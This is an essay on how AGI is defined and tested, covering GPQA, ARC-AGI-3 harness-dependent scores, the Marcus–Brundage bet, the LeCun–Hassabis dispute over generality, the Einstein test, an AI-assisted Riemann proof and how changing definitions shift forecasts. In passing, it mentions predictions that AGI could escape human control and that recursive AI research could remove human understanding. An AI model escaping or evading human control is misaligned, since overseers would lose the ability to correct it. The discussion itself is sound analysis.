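Several of the tests that replaced older ones are far too hard for most people. One is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who had a doctorate in the relevant field, or were working toward one, answered 65 percent correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34 percent correctly, even with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question. Guessing would have scored 25 percent. By the end of 2025, leading models scored above 90 percent on the test's hardest subset.

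The 65 percent expert score also combines the results of several people, as with Ana, Ben and Chloe. Biologists answered the biology questions and physicists the physics questions, so a single specialist who took the whole test would probably do worse.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Specialists wrote the questions, and the organizers kept only those that the leading models of the time had failed to answer. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 57.2 percent with tools, according to the AGI Society.

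That method of choosing questions can make a machine look worse than people even when it is much better. Suppose an examiner starts with 1,000 questions, of which a machine can answer 900 and a typical person 400. The examiner throws out every question the machine got right. If the typical person can answer 5 of the 100 that remain, the person scores 5 percent on the finished exam and the machine scores zero.

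Once a test is *saturated*, meaning that leading systems all score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them, developers need a harder one to measure further progress. But it is a mistake to treat a low score on the harder test as evidence that a machine is below human level.

FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, has a partial human baseline. In 2025 Epoch ran a contest in which eight teams of strong mathematics students and specialists tried 23 of the problems. The average team solved 19 percent, and the eight teams combined solved 35 percent. The contest did not cover Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, on which Astra scored 97.6 percent. Requiring a machine to solve these problems to count as AGI demands more than nearly all professional mathematicians can do.

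### ARC-AGI and its two sets of scores

ARC Prize built its ARC-AGI tests from tasks that people could solve but machines could not. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The organization has made three versions of the test, each harder than the last. The first two used visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small video games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

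ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It says that humans can solve all of the games. This is a claim about people as a group, as it was with ARC-AGI-2.

The test also measures how many actions a player needs. For each level of a game, the human baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed that level. This excludes people who got stuck, so the baseline is somewhat more demanding than a typical player's performance. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

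Astra's scores on the same games depended on which *harness* ARC Prize used, meaning the software that connects a model to a test. Its best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it keeps only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and it condenses long conversations so that they stay within the model's length limit.

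In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with the one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

OpenAI had argued for the second kind of setup before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game with the two features switched on. No leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

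TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press coverage then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Those scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models with each other because every model works under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Few people would do well if they forgot everything between moves except their own notes. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That requirement could exclude a system that, given a normal short-term memory, learns a new game as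 well as a person does.

When ARC Prize released the test, it said that a saturated score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's results. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems in the real world. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI" and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

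### Astra and the tests people have proposed

The AGI Society compared Astra with a much longer list of tests in September 2026. The list included Turing's game, Nils Nilsson's employment test and the "coffee test", in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. It also included the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers cannot explain from the system's design.

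The AGI Society found evidence of several parts of general intelligence in Astra, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. Even for Turing's game, the comparison had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. The missing results do not show that Astra would fail those tests.

It is also hard to tell from the published scores how Astra compares with people. The AGI Society listed 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, but gave no human scores for comparison. A typical office worker might score 30 percent on AutomationBench, which would put Astra ahead, or 80 percent, which would put it far behind.

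The AGI Society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. Crediting Astra with both would be the same error as treating several human specialists as one person.

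One of the lists in the comparison came from a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

They say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need expert ability and four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". They do not say which tasks belong in which group, so the ratings in the table below are estimates.

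| Task | Could an ordinary person do it? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and answer questions about it | Yes |
| Do the same for a new novel | Yes |
| Write short biographies and obituaries as good as the New York Times's, with no invented facts | No, this takes a skilled writer |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Yes, for many people |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No, this takes a lawyer |
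| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug | No, and few programmers could |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction | No |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | No |
| Turn proofs from many areas of mathematics into a form a computer can check | No, this takes specialists |

On this count an ordinary person could do three of the ten tasks. The obituary task was probably one of the four meant for ordinary adults, but a later amendment required New York Times quality. Someone who could do all four ordinary tasks and both expert ones would have only six. To reach eight, that person would also need two of the four hardest, for example by earning a Pulitzer-level reputation in both fiction and non-fiction and also writing films worthy of an Oscar, so probably nobody alive could pass.

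The bet is more lenient in other ways. It leaves out physical tasks and allows a system to be tailored somewhat to each task, with up to about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. Marcus and Brundage took their criteria from two earlier essays by Marcus, which covered both AGI and "intelligence on par with leading humans", so the list mixed two standards from the beginning.

Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be *strong evidence* of generality, but they did not say that a machine with fewer successes must lack it. A test that serves only as strong evidence can reasonably demand more than AGI requires, just as someone can lose an Olympic race and still be able to run. The list becomes an inflated standard when someone uses it to show that a machine is not AGI.

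According to the AGI Society, Marcus cited his ten tasks when he disputed the claim that Astra was AGI. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester objected that Marcus had helped write the 2025 definition, which was based on a well-educated adult, but then turned to these tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. Marcus had published the tasks almost two years before Astra appeared, so he did not invent them to exclude it. But Forrester is right that Marcus had endorsed an easier standard in the meantime.

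### When replacing a test is a correction

People who replace a test after a machine passes it may have a good reason. A test is a *proxy*, an easy measurement that stands in for a hard one. If a machine passes without the wider ability the test was supposed to reveal, the proxy was poor. Hofstadter expected champion-level chess to require general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it did not, so it would have been a mistake to keep using chess to test for general intelligence.

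Probability makes the argument more exact. Let G mean that a machine has general intelligence and T that it passes the test. The strength of the evidence from a pass is

P(T | G) / P(T | not G)

which is how many times more likely a general machine is to pass than a machine that is not general.

Suppose an observer in 1980 thought a future chess machine had a 10 percent chance of being general. The observer also thought a general machine would have a 90 percent chance of beating the world champion, and a narrow one only a 1 percent chance. A win would then be 90 times as likely from a general machine as from a narrow one, and would raise the probability that the machine was general from 10 to about 91 percent. If the observer then learned that narrow machines could win half the time, a win would be only 1.8 times as likely from a general machine, and would raise the probability only to about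 17 percent.

This kind of correction needs separate evidence that the machine lacked the wider ability. That evidence was easy to find for Deep Blue, which could only play chess, but it is harder to find for a system that can attempt almost any task. People who deny that such a system is intelligent only because they are convinced no machine could be will treat every pass as evidence against the test.

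*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, suggests another way to tell correction from evasion, using a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos called changes to a theory progressive if they led to new predictions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, for example, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. He called changes degenerating if they explained old observations but predicted nothing new, as when astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding smaller circles to the planets' paths.

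The essay counts the ARC-AGI series as progressive because each version comes with an account of which abilities are missing and a way to measure them. By contrast, a critic who responds to every new result with another reason it doesn't count is only protecting a conclusion.

Astra's results give some support to this favorable view of ARC Prize, which had made a prediction that could fail. It had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games. When Astra used fewer actions than people, ARC Prize said it had expected otherwise and called the result a "material milestone". But Lakatos also wanted some of a theory's new predictions to come true. A researcher who keeps wrongly predicting that AI will lack some ability is being honest but may still have a poor theory of intelligence.

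Stating in advance what a pass would imply also helps. ARC Prize warned beforehand that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not move the bar when it declined to call Astra AGI. But if the makers of every test say only that a pass is not proof, machines could pass all of them without changing anyone's mind. Test makers would be more useful if they named the objection that a pass could remove. For example, a critic could promise to stop citing poor memory once a system matches the median adult on a three-month memory test.

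Giving the new test to ordinary people is another useful check. If most of them fail, it may still be a good measure of progress or of superintelligence, but it cannot be used to correct a test of human-level ability. In December 2024, François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, proposed a stopping point that includes this check. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI.

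ARC Prize may not follow that rule in its next tests, because it is considering how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Most people have never made an important invention, and nobody has redesigned their own brain to become more intelligent. A machine could therefore fail such a test without being worse than an ordinary person at anything.

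## Definitions that ask for more than any person can do

Some researchers want a goal for AI that no person could meet. They think matching people is the wrong aim, partly because human intelligence is narrower than it seems. Others keep the name AGI but reserve it for machines that can make discoveries like Einstein's.

### Whether people are general

On a podcast in December 2025, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". He said people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and our belief that we are general is "simply an illusion" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

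Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of thing, such as planning, walking and abstract thinking. The second is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They call both reasons circular because both define generality by what humans do, which guarantees that humans have it.

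Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. It is not very hard to write a program that plays far better than he does, so they conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is hard for people and easy for computers. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people don't notice most of what they can't do.

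Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and Elon Musk agreed. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means doing well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis meant something weaker by general intelligence, a design that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called brains and today's large AI models "approximate Turing Machines", after Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

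Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are not general in Hassabis's sense either. They doubt that brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, but argue that even if this were true, a real person would still have limited memory, time and attention, and could handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The words "enough time" are a weak point in Hassabis's argument. Suppose a chess program takes a billion simple steps to choose a move. A person with pencil and paper could carry out the same steps at one per second and play just as well, but each move would take about 32 years. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran similarly wrote, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a universal Turing machine usually runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates and could therefore count as much less intelligent.

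Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is harder to dismiss. People have learned to do many things that evolution never prepared them for, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves praise the human ability to adapt. So the two sides disagree less about what people can do than about whether to call it general. In ordinary speech, something can be general without covering everything, as a general store sells many kinds of goods but not every kind.

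### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from a mathematical result, the "No Free Lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a version of it for optimisation in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that no method of learning or searching is better than any other on average across all possible problems.

Suppose a program has to guess the answers to three yes-or-no questions. There are eight possible answer keys (2 × 2 × 2). For each question, the answer is yes in four keys and no in the other four, so any set of guesses averages 1.5 correct answers across all eight keys. By this average, a program that has studied hundreds of earlier questions does no better than one that always guesses yes.

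This average gives every key the same weight, including keys with no pattern. If the only possible keys were "all yes" and "all no", a program that saw the first answer and repeated it would get the other two right every time. The theorem rules out a method that beats all others on every conceivable problem, but a method could still do well across the problems that actually occur in the world. In his reply to LeCun, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from.

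Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. That is true if every task needs separate learning, but someone who has learned to read does not have to learn again for each new book. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure. It can also hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity inside a model.

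Their favourite example of specialisation is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They think a system that also had to fold laundry would be worse at predicting proteins unless it had something like a separate specialised part for each job. Some language models already work a bit like this, sending each piece of text to different parts of the network. But from the outside, a system that reliably sent each job to the right part would be hard to tell from a single general system.

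### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The last three differ because people are bad at some important tasks, such as predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and can do some unimportant ones, such as juggling while reciting a poem. Combining the two requirements with the four sets of tasks gives eight kinds of definition. They leave out definitions that require inner experience, because no engineering test could detect it.

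The paper then rejects the existing definitions as impossible to achieve, inconsistent or impossible to assess. Its table of failures has seven entries, four of them for inconsistency, including the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as the standard. The usual complaint is that a definition calls something general when it covers only human tasks or only important ones. This complaint has little force if "general" means covering a wide range rather than everything, as it does in "general store". The paper's reply is that wording matters a great deal when it names the goal of an entire field. The sentence from OpenAI's charter appears in the table twice, once under the name of Morris and colleagues, and fails for a different reason each time.

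Their replacement is *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. In the abstract, they describe the second ability as filling in gaps "where humans are incapable".

No person could meet this definition. Carlsen learned to beat everyone at chess, but he could not also learn to beat every surgeon at surgery and every violinist at the violin. SAI is stricter than the best-human-per-task standard because the system must beat the best human, not just equal them, and because the tasks include some that no human can do. It is easier in that the system does not need all the skills at once.

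The abstract requires superiority at anything *important* that people can do, while the formal definition requires it at *any* task. The paper does not explain how to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful. It proposes to measure SAI by how fast a system learns new tasks, but a faster learner can have a narrower range. One system might learn 90 out of 100 tasks to a superhuman level in a day each but never be able to learn the other ten, while another might need a year for each task but be able to learn all 100 to that level. The first is far faster, but only the second could satisfy the definition.

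SAI does not raise the standard for AGI, because its inventors want to drop that term. Calling a machine "not SAI" does not imply that it is less capable than a person. The philosophers who describe AI as a "strange intelligence" also deny that human abilities are a neutral standard, but they do not require machines to exceed those abilities.

### Rediscovering relativity

Hassabis defends the word "general" and keeps the name AGI, but one of his tests is far beyond most people. In February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI", he said.

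He described another version in April, in a live interview, Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*. This time the system's knowledge stopped at 1901, and it had to produce what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. He called it "my Einstein test" and suggested that somebody should run it from time to time. In his view, a system that passed would be close to inventing something truly new. By October, the version in circulation was again the one with general relativity, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

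Einstein published the central idea behind general relativity, that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, in 1907. A system that knew the physics of 1911 could therefore start from his work, while a system in the 1901 version could not.

Hassabis has made other demands like this. He told Y Combinator that he wanted a system that could invent Go from a description of a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn and lifetimes to master. He also wanted one that could come up with a new set of problems as deep as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. People have done things like each of these, but no one person has done all of them.

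He nevertheless defines AGI as human-level cognition with the full range of human abilities. These statements are consistent only if "human" means what the species can do at its best. If it means a typical human, the Einstein test demands far too much. Strictly speaking, though, he said in February only that passing the test would be enough for AGI. The abilities he described to Y Combinator as *required* were more ordinary, such as learning continually and performing more consistently across tasks.

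The test would also be difficult to run. A current model has read thousands of accounts of relativity, so it would have to be retrained from scratch on old texts. The researcher Michael Hla tried something similar on a small scale, training a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion *tokens* (words and pieces of words) written before 1900, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*. The model showed flashes of insight into later physics but no real understanding. That result is weak evidence of what larger models could do, because they learn from trillions of tokens. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train one, so a failure could come from too little text rather than a lack of creativity.

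In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind gives a reason to expect large language models to fail even with more text. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction draws conclusions from premises, induction finds general rules in many observations, and abduction invents a hypothesis that would explain an observation. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too few relevant observations to reach his theory by induction, and could not have deduced its basic assumptions because deduction has to start from assumptions. That leaves abduction, which Einstein described as a "jump" from experience to axioms. Zahavy thinks language models could plausibly do the deduction that follows but cannot make the jump.

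Even if this history is right, it doesn't prove anything about language models. People also use abduction in everyday life, as when a homeowner sees a damp ceiling and guesses that a pipe has burst. AI coding agents do something similar when they guess why a program crashed and test the guess. Zahavy needs to explain why they can make these small jumps but not large ones. If the jumps differ only in size, the relativity test measures an exceptional level of an ability that most people have to a modest degree.

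### The case in Nature for a lower bar

Like LeCun, Chen and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can do everything, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They think it would be unfair to require a machine to do what no person can. Johnson lists four things that they do not require of general intelligence.

General intelligence does not require perfection, since even experts make mistakes in their own subjects. It does not require universality either, since people are generally intelligent although they cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. A system also does not need to be superintelligent, or to be humanlike, because the human brain is only one possible design.

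Chen and colleagues rely on behaviour as evidence of intelligence, since people judge their colleagues' intelligence the same way. Leading models have reached only the middle of their three tiers of evidence, but they do not require the top tier, revolutionary discovery, because few people reach it. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". LeCun would reject the premise that humans possess general intelligence. Chen and colleagues call the view that even humans lack it coherent, but set it aside.

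Much of the comment answers objections. Critics say that language models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Critics also object that models do not set their own goals. The authors think an oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent.

To the complaint that models need far more examples than children do, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a single year. This reply works only if intelligence is about doing. Someone who thinks it is about learning would say that the faster player had more of it, even though the two now play equally well. The two sides therefore disagree on Goldfeder and colleagues' first question, whether a system must do or learn.

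### Objections to the lower bar

On Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, several philosophers criticised the comment. Daniel Story noted that it first defines AGI as doing "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", then dismisses the demand for a body as a bias toward humans. He replied that the definition itself refers to humans, and that some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement. Will Conner thought that general intelligence might require a system to form new goals in new situations, and that the comment addressed only the easier question of whether an oracle could be *intelligent*.

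Elisa Freschi objected to a comparison of AI "hallucinations" with human false memories, because models make mistakes that people would not. Another reader added that professors can usually tell which of their own answers are shaky. This is a good objection to relying on a model, and ordinary people are also fairly good at recognizing when their answers are shaky.

The deepest disagreement is about whether a system's outputs are enough evidence that it is intelligent. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, asked readers to imagine a look-up table that lists a sensible reply to every possible message. It could hold any typed conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. Outputs alone are therefore not enough to show that a system is intelligent, and it matters how the system produced them. When people judge each other, they already know that the other person has a human brain and isn't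 secretly getting answers from a phone. Maudlin compared this to buying fruit, where a quick look is enough in an ordinary shop, but not for someone who knows that many people have been making convincing fakes.

The table could never exist. With 30 symbols, there are 30^1000, or about 10^1477, possible messages of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin knows this and says his point is about concepts. He is right that good output does not logically guarantee intelligence. But good output is stronger evidence of intelligence once the table is ruled out, because a machine of realistic size must use some shortcut that works for messages it has not encountered before. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at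 issue.

*AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature by Alfredo Vannacci (2026), also appeals to how the outputs came about. Vannacci argues that people treat human intelligence as real partly because nobody has another explanation for human behaviour, whereas language models can be explained by next-token prediction, which engineers built them to do. He would accept AGI only if that mechanism could not fully account for a system's behaviour. But a complete account of neurons might someday explain human behaviour just as fully, and few people would then decide that humans had never been intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also does not explain *how* it predicts the next line of a correct proof. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

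People easily meet Maudlin's standard for intelligence, and neither he nor Vannacci asks machines to perform better than people. But no test score could ever show that a machine meets that standard. When another reader asked him whether a machine might do well enough to count as intelligent on its results alone, he answered, "No, of course not".

In the blog post *Turing cycles*, a philosopher objects to the label instead. The philosopher thinks the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use interchangeably with superintelligence and associate with robots from films. Human-level intelligence is also a "grab bag" of abilities, so whether AI has it can have more than one answer.

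### The argument from predicted effects

The case for a demanding definition rests on the effects people expect AGI to have, rather than on any theory of intelligence. For years, people predicted that AGI would take over scientific research, transform the economy and perhaps escape human control. Most people could not do the work behind these changes, such as making a major discovery or building a large company. A machine with the abilities of an ordinary person might therefore be an AGI by some definitions but cause few of these effects.

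On one view, AGI should remain the name for the machines that people were warned about, because changing the meaning of a word associated with a warning can be dangerous. If newspapers announced the arrival of AGI and nothing dramatic happened for two years, many readers would conclude that the warnings had been wrong, although those machines had not yet been built.

The speed of research gives this argument a more exact form. Suppose AI can do a share *f* of the work in a research project 100 times faster than people can, and people have to do the rest at their usual speed. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

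1 / ((1 − f) + f/100)

| Share of the work AI can do | Project goes faster by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

Automating the last 1 percent of the work doubles the speed and lets the project continue without a person having to understand the results. If the AI is doing research on AI, each round could produce a better researcher for the next. People who worry about losing control therefore have good reason to want a name for a system that can do every step, even if it seems only slightly better than the one before.

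This is a strong argument for having such a name, but a weaker one for using "AGI". Research that goes nine times faster would already be a drastic change, and a public waiting for the announcement of AGI might not notice it. A machine of ordinary ability could also have large effects if its owners ran a million copies. Many of the most serious warnings are about superintelligence, which already has its own name. Earlier definitions of AGI also varied so much that people who use the term for the old predictions may be thinking of different machines.

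A machine's effects also depend on things besides its abilities, such as whether a government bans it or whether it costs too much to run. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence rather than part of it. They think AI companies have set commercial standards that no individual person would meet, such as perfect reliability.

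### Working out what one does not know

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks of AGI as the ability to work out how to do something one does not yet know how to do. A long list of skills is not enough. In March 2024 he wrote in an FAQ, *Artificial General Intelligence*, that ChatGPT was definitely not what he meant and that no such system existed yet.

One of Byrnes's examples is learning to drive. A teenager needs about thirty hours of practice, while self-driving systems train on enormous amounts of driving data. Because the teenager has already spent more than sixteen years learning about the world, Byrnes proposes a fairer comparison, in which a general learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then gets thirty hours in a car. He says no existing program could learn to drive as well as a person this way. If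 one could, companies would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what they did.

By this standard, most adults are generally intelligent. But Byrnes also gives a much harder example, an AI that founds a company alone and builds it over several years until it earns a billion dollars a year. A critic on the forum where he posted it complained that almost nobody could do that. The critic wrote that working things out is a common ability, but Byrnes was asking for it at the level of a genius. Byrnes answered that the company was an illustration and not part of his definition. He had chosen something obviously beyond current systems for readers who thought that a machine that could pass the hardest exams had nothing left to learn.

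The critic's complaint is a fair objection to the example but not to the definition, because a test based on driving, or on a new job in an unfamiliar office, could measure the same ability without requiring genius. The example does suit the argument from predicted effects, since a machine that could build such a company would change the economy.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day in *Lean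 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so this demand exceeds what almost anyone can do. The table compares it with the demands above.

| Demand | Who could meet it? | Does the proof meet it? |
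|---|---|---|
| Reach expert level in a difficult field | Many trained people | Yes |
| Make a revolutionary discovery | A few people | Yes, in mathematics, with a person's guidance |
| Pose new problems as deep as the famous ones | A few people | No |
| Derive relativity from earlier physics | Einstein | No |
| Learn to exceed humans at any task | Nobody | For one task only |
| Learn an unfamiliar job from modest experience | Most adults | No evidence either way |

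The strongest case for changing one's mind concerns the second demand. Chen and colleagues put revolutionary discovery in their highest tier, above anything they thought necessary for general intelligence. A language model has now helped to prove something that nobody had known how to prove, and anyone who claimed in February that such models could only recombine what they had read has to explain how it did so.

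Hassabis can still withhold the AGI label without changing his position. In April he told Y Combinator that solving the Riemann hypothesis would be amazing and was perhaps "a couple of years" away, but that posing new problems of that quality would be "another level harder". The proof came less than seven months later, sooner than he had estimated, but he had already said that it would not be the hardest test. The harder test would be to pose a problem like the one Bernhard Riemann posed, which mathematicians worked on for more than a century and a half.

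Zahavy had also conceded in January that a language model could plausibly prove theorems from established premises. The proof still challenges his argument somewhat. Every step in a finished proof is deduction, but finding one can involve guessing which new concepts will help, which looks like a small version of his jump. Claude did work out something that it could not have looked up, but Byrnes could reasonably ask whether it could do the same in a field where it had read very little, and with no mathematician to choose the approach. LeCun and his co-authors would probably welcome the proof as an example of what a system can do when it concentrates on a single problem.

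A doubter can be consistent in this way and still hold a standard that most people would fail. Nearly everyone would fail to discover relativity, and a doubter who waits for a machine to do it should say so. Doubters who want a machine to learn a new job don't have this problem, since most people can do that. Anyone who said before November that proving the Riemann hypothesis would be enough for AGI should now either accept that AGI has arrived or admit that they have changed their criterion.

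## How the definition changes the forecast

Anyone who changes their criterion for AGI also has to change the date by which they expect it. Suppose one definition asks a machine to do 18 of 20 tasks and another asks for all 20. Every machine that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one, so for any date t,

P(a machine meets the stricter definition by t) ≤ P(a machine meets the looser definition by t)

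Forecasters often summarise their beliefs with a *median*, the date by which they think the chance reaches 50 percent. The median for a stricter definition can't be earlier than the median for a looser one, because any machine that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one. Someone whose median is 2031 for a machine that can do all 20 tasks, but 2033 for one that can do at least 18 of them, has made a logical mistake, however AI develops.

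The rule works only if one definition includes all of the other's requirements, and definitions with similar names often don't meet that condition. For example, if one test includes assembling a model car and another includes playing a video game instead, neither is stricter than the other.

The pace of progress determines how much a stricter definition delays the forecast date. If a machine gains 10 points a year, raising the pass mark by 20 points adds two years. If its score doubles every year, doubling the pass mark adds only one year, however high the mark already was. People who expect scores to keep doubling have less reason to argue over definitions than people who expect steady gains.

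### Separating evidence from definition

Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2025 that AGI would arrive in 2032. After a year of fast progress, the same definition would lead the forecaster to predict 2029, but the forecaster adopts a stricter definition and predicts 2034. The predicted date is now two years later, even though the forecaster expects AGI under the original definition three years earlier than before.

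Let D(d, e) be the median date for definition d on the evidence available in year e. Then

D(new, 2026) − D(old, 2025) = [D(old, 2026) − D(old, 2025)] + [D(new, 2026) − D(old, 2026)]

The first bracket is the effect of evidence, 2029 − 2032 = −3 years. The second is the effect of the definition, 2034 − 2029 = +5 years. Their sum is the two-year slip from 2032 to 2034.

This split is not the only possible one. Suppose the forecaster, if asked in 2025, would have given 2040 for the stricter definition.

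| | Evidence in 2025 | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 2032 | 2029 |
| New definition | 2040 | 2034 |

The headline date moves from the top left of the table to the bottom right. Going along the top row and then down, the new evidence makes the date three years earlier and the new definition makes it five years later. Going down and then along the bottom row, the definition adds eight years and the evidence removes six. Both splits are correct. They differ because the new evidence also shortened the expected gap between the two definitions, from eight years to five. Either way, the definition delayed the date by more than the evidence brought it forward. A reader who sees only the two headline dates can't work out either split.

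### When the bar keeps moving

A definition can also change a little every year. Let G be the gap between a machine's ability and the bar, c the yearly rise in ability and b the yearly rise in the bar. The machine reaches the bar after

T = G / (c − b)

If AI ability is 40 points below the bar for AGI and rises by 10 points a year while the bar rises by 6, it will reach the bar in 10 years. Someone who assumes the bar is fixed would forecast four years.

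| Years passed | Remaining gap | Naive estimate of years left | Date the naive forecaster now gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4 | Year 4 |
| 2 | 32 | 3.2 | Year 5.2 |
| 4 | 24 | 2.4 | Year 6.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.8 | Year 8.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Year 10 |

The naive forecaster keeps getting a little closer to being right, but the predicted date slips by 0.6 years each year. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a review of changing forecasts, points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they can, they should make the revision now. In this example, someone who noticed the regular slip could work out the right answer without knowing its cause.

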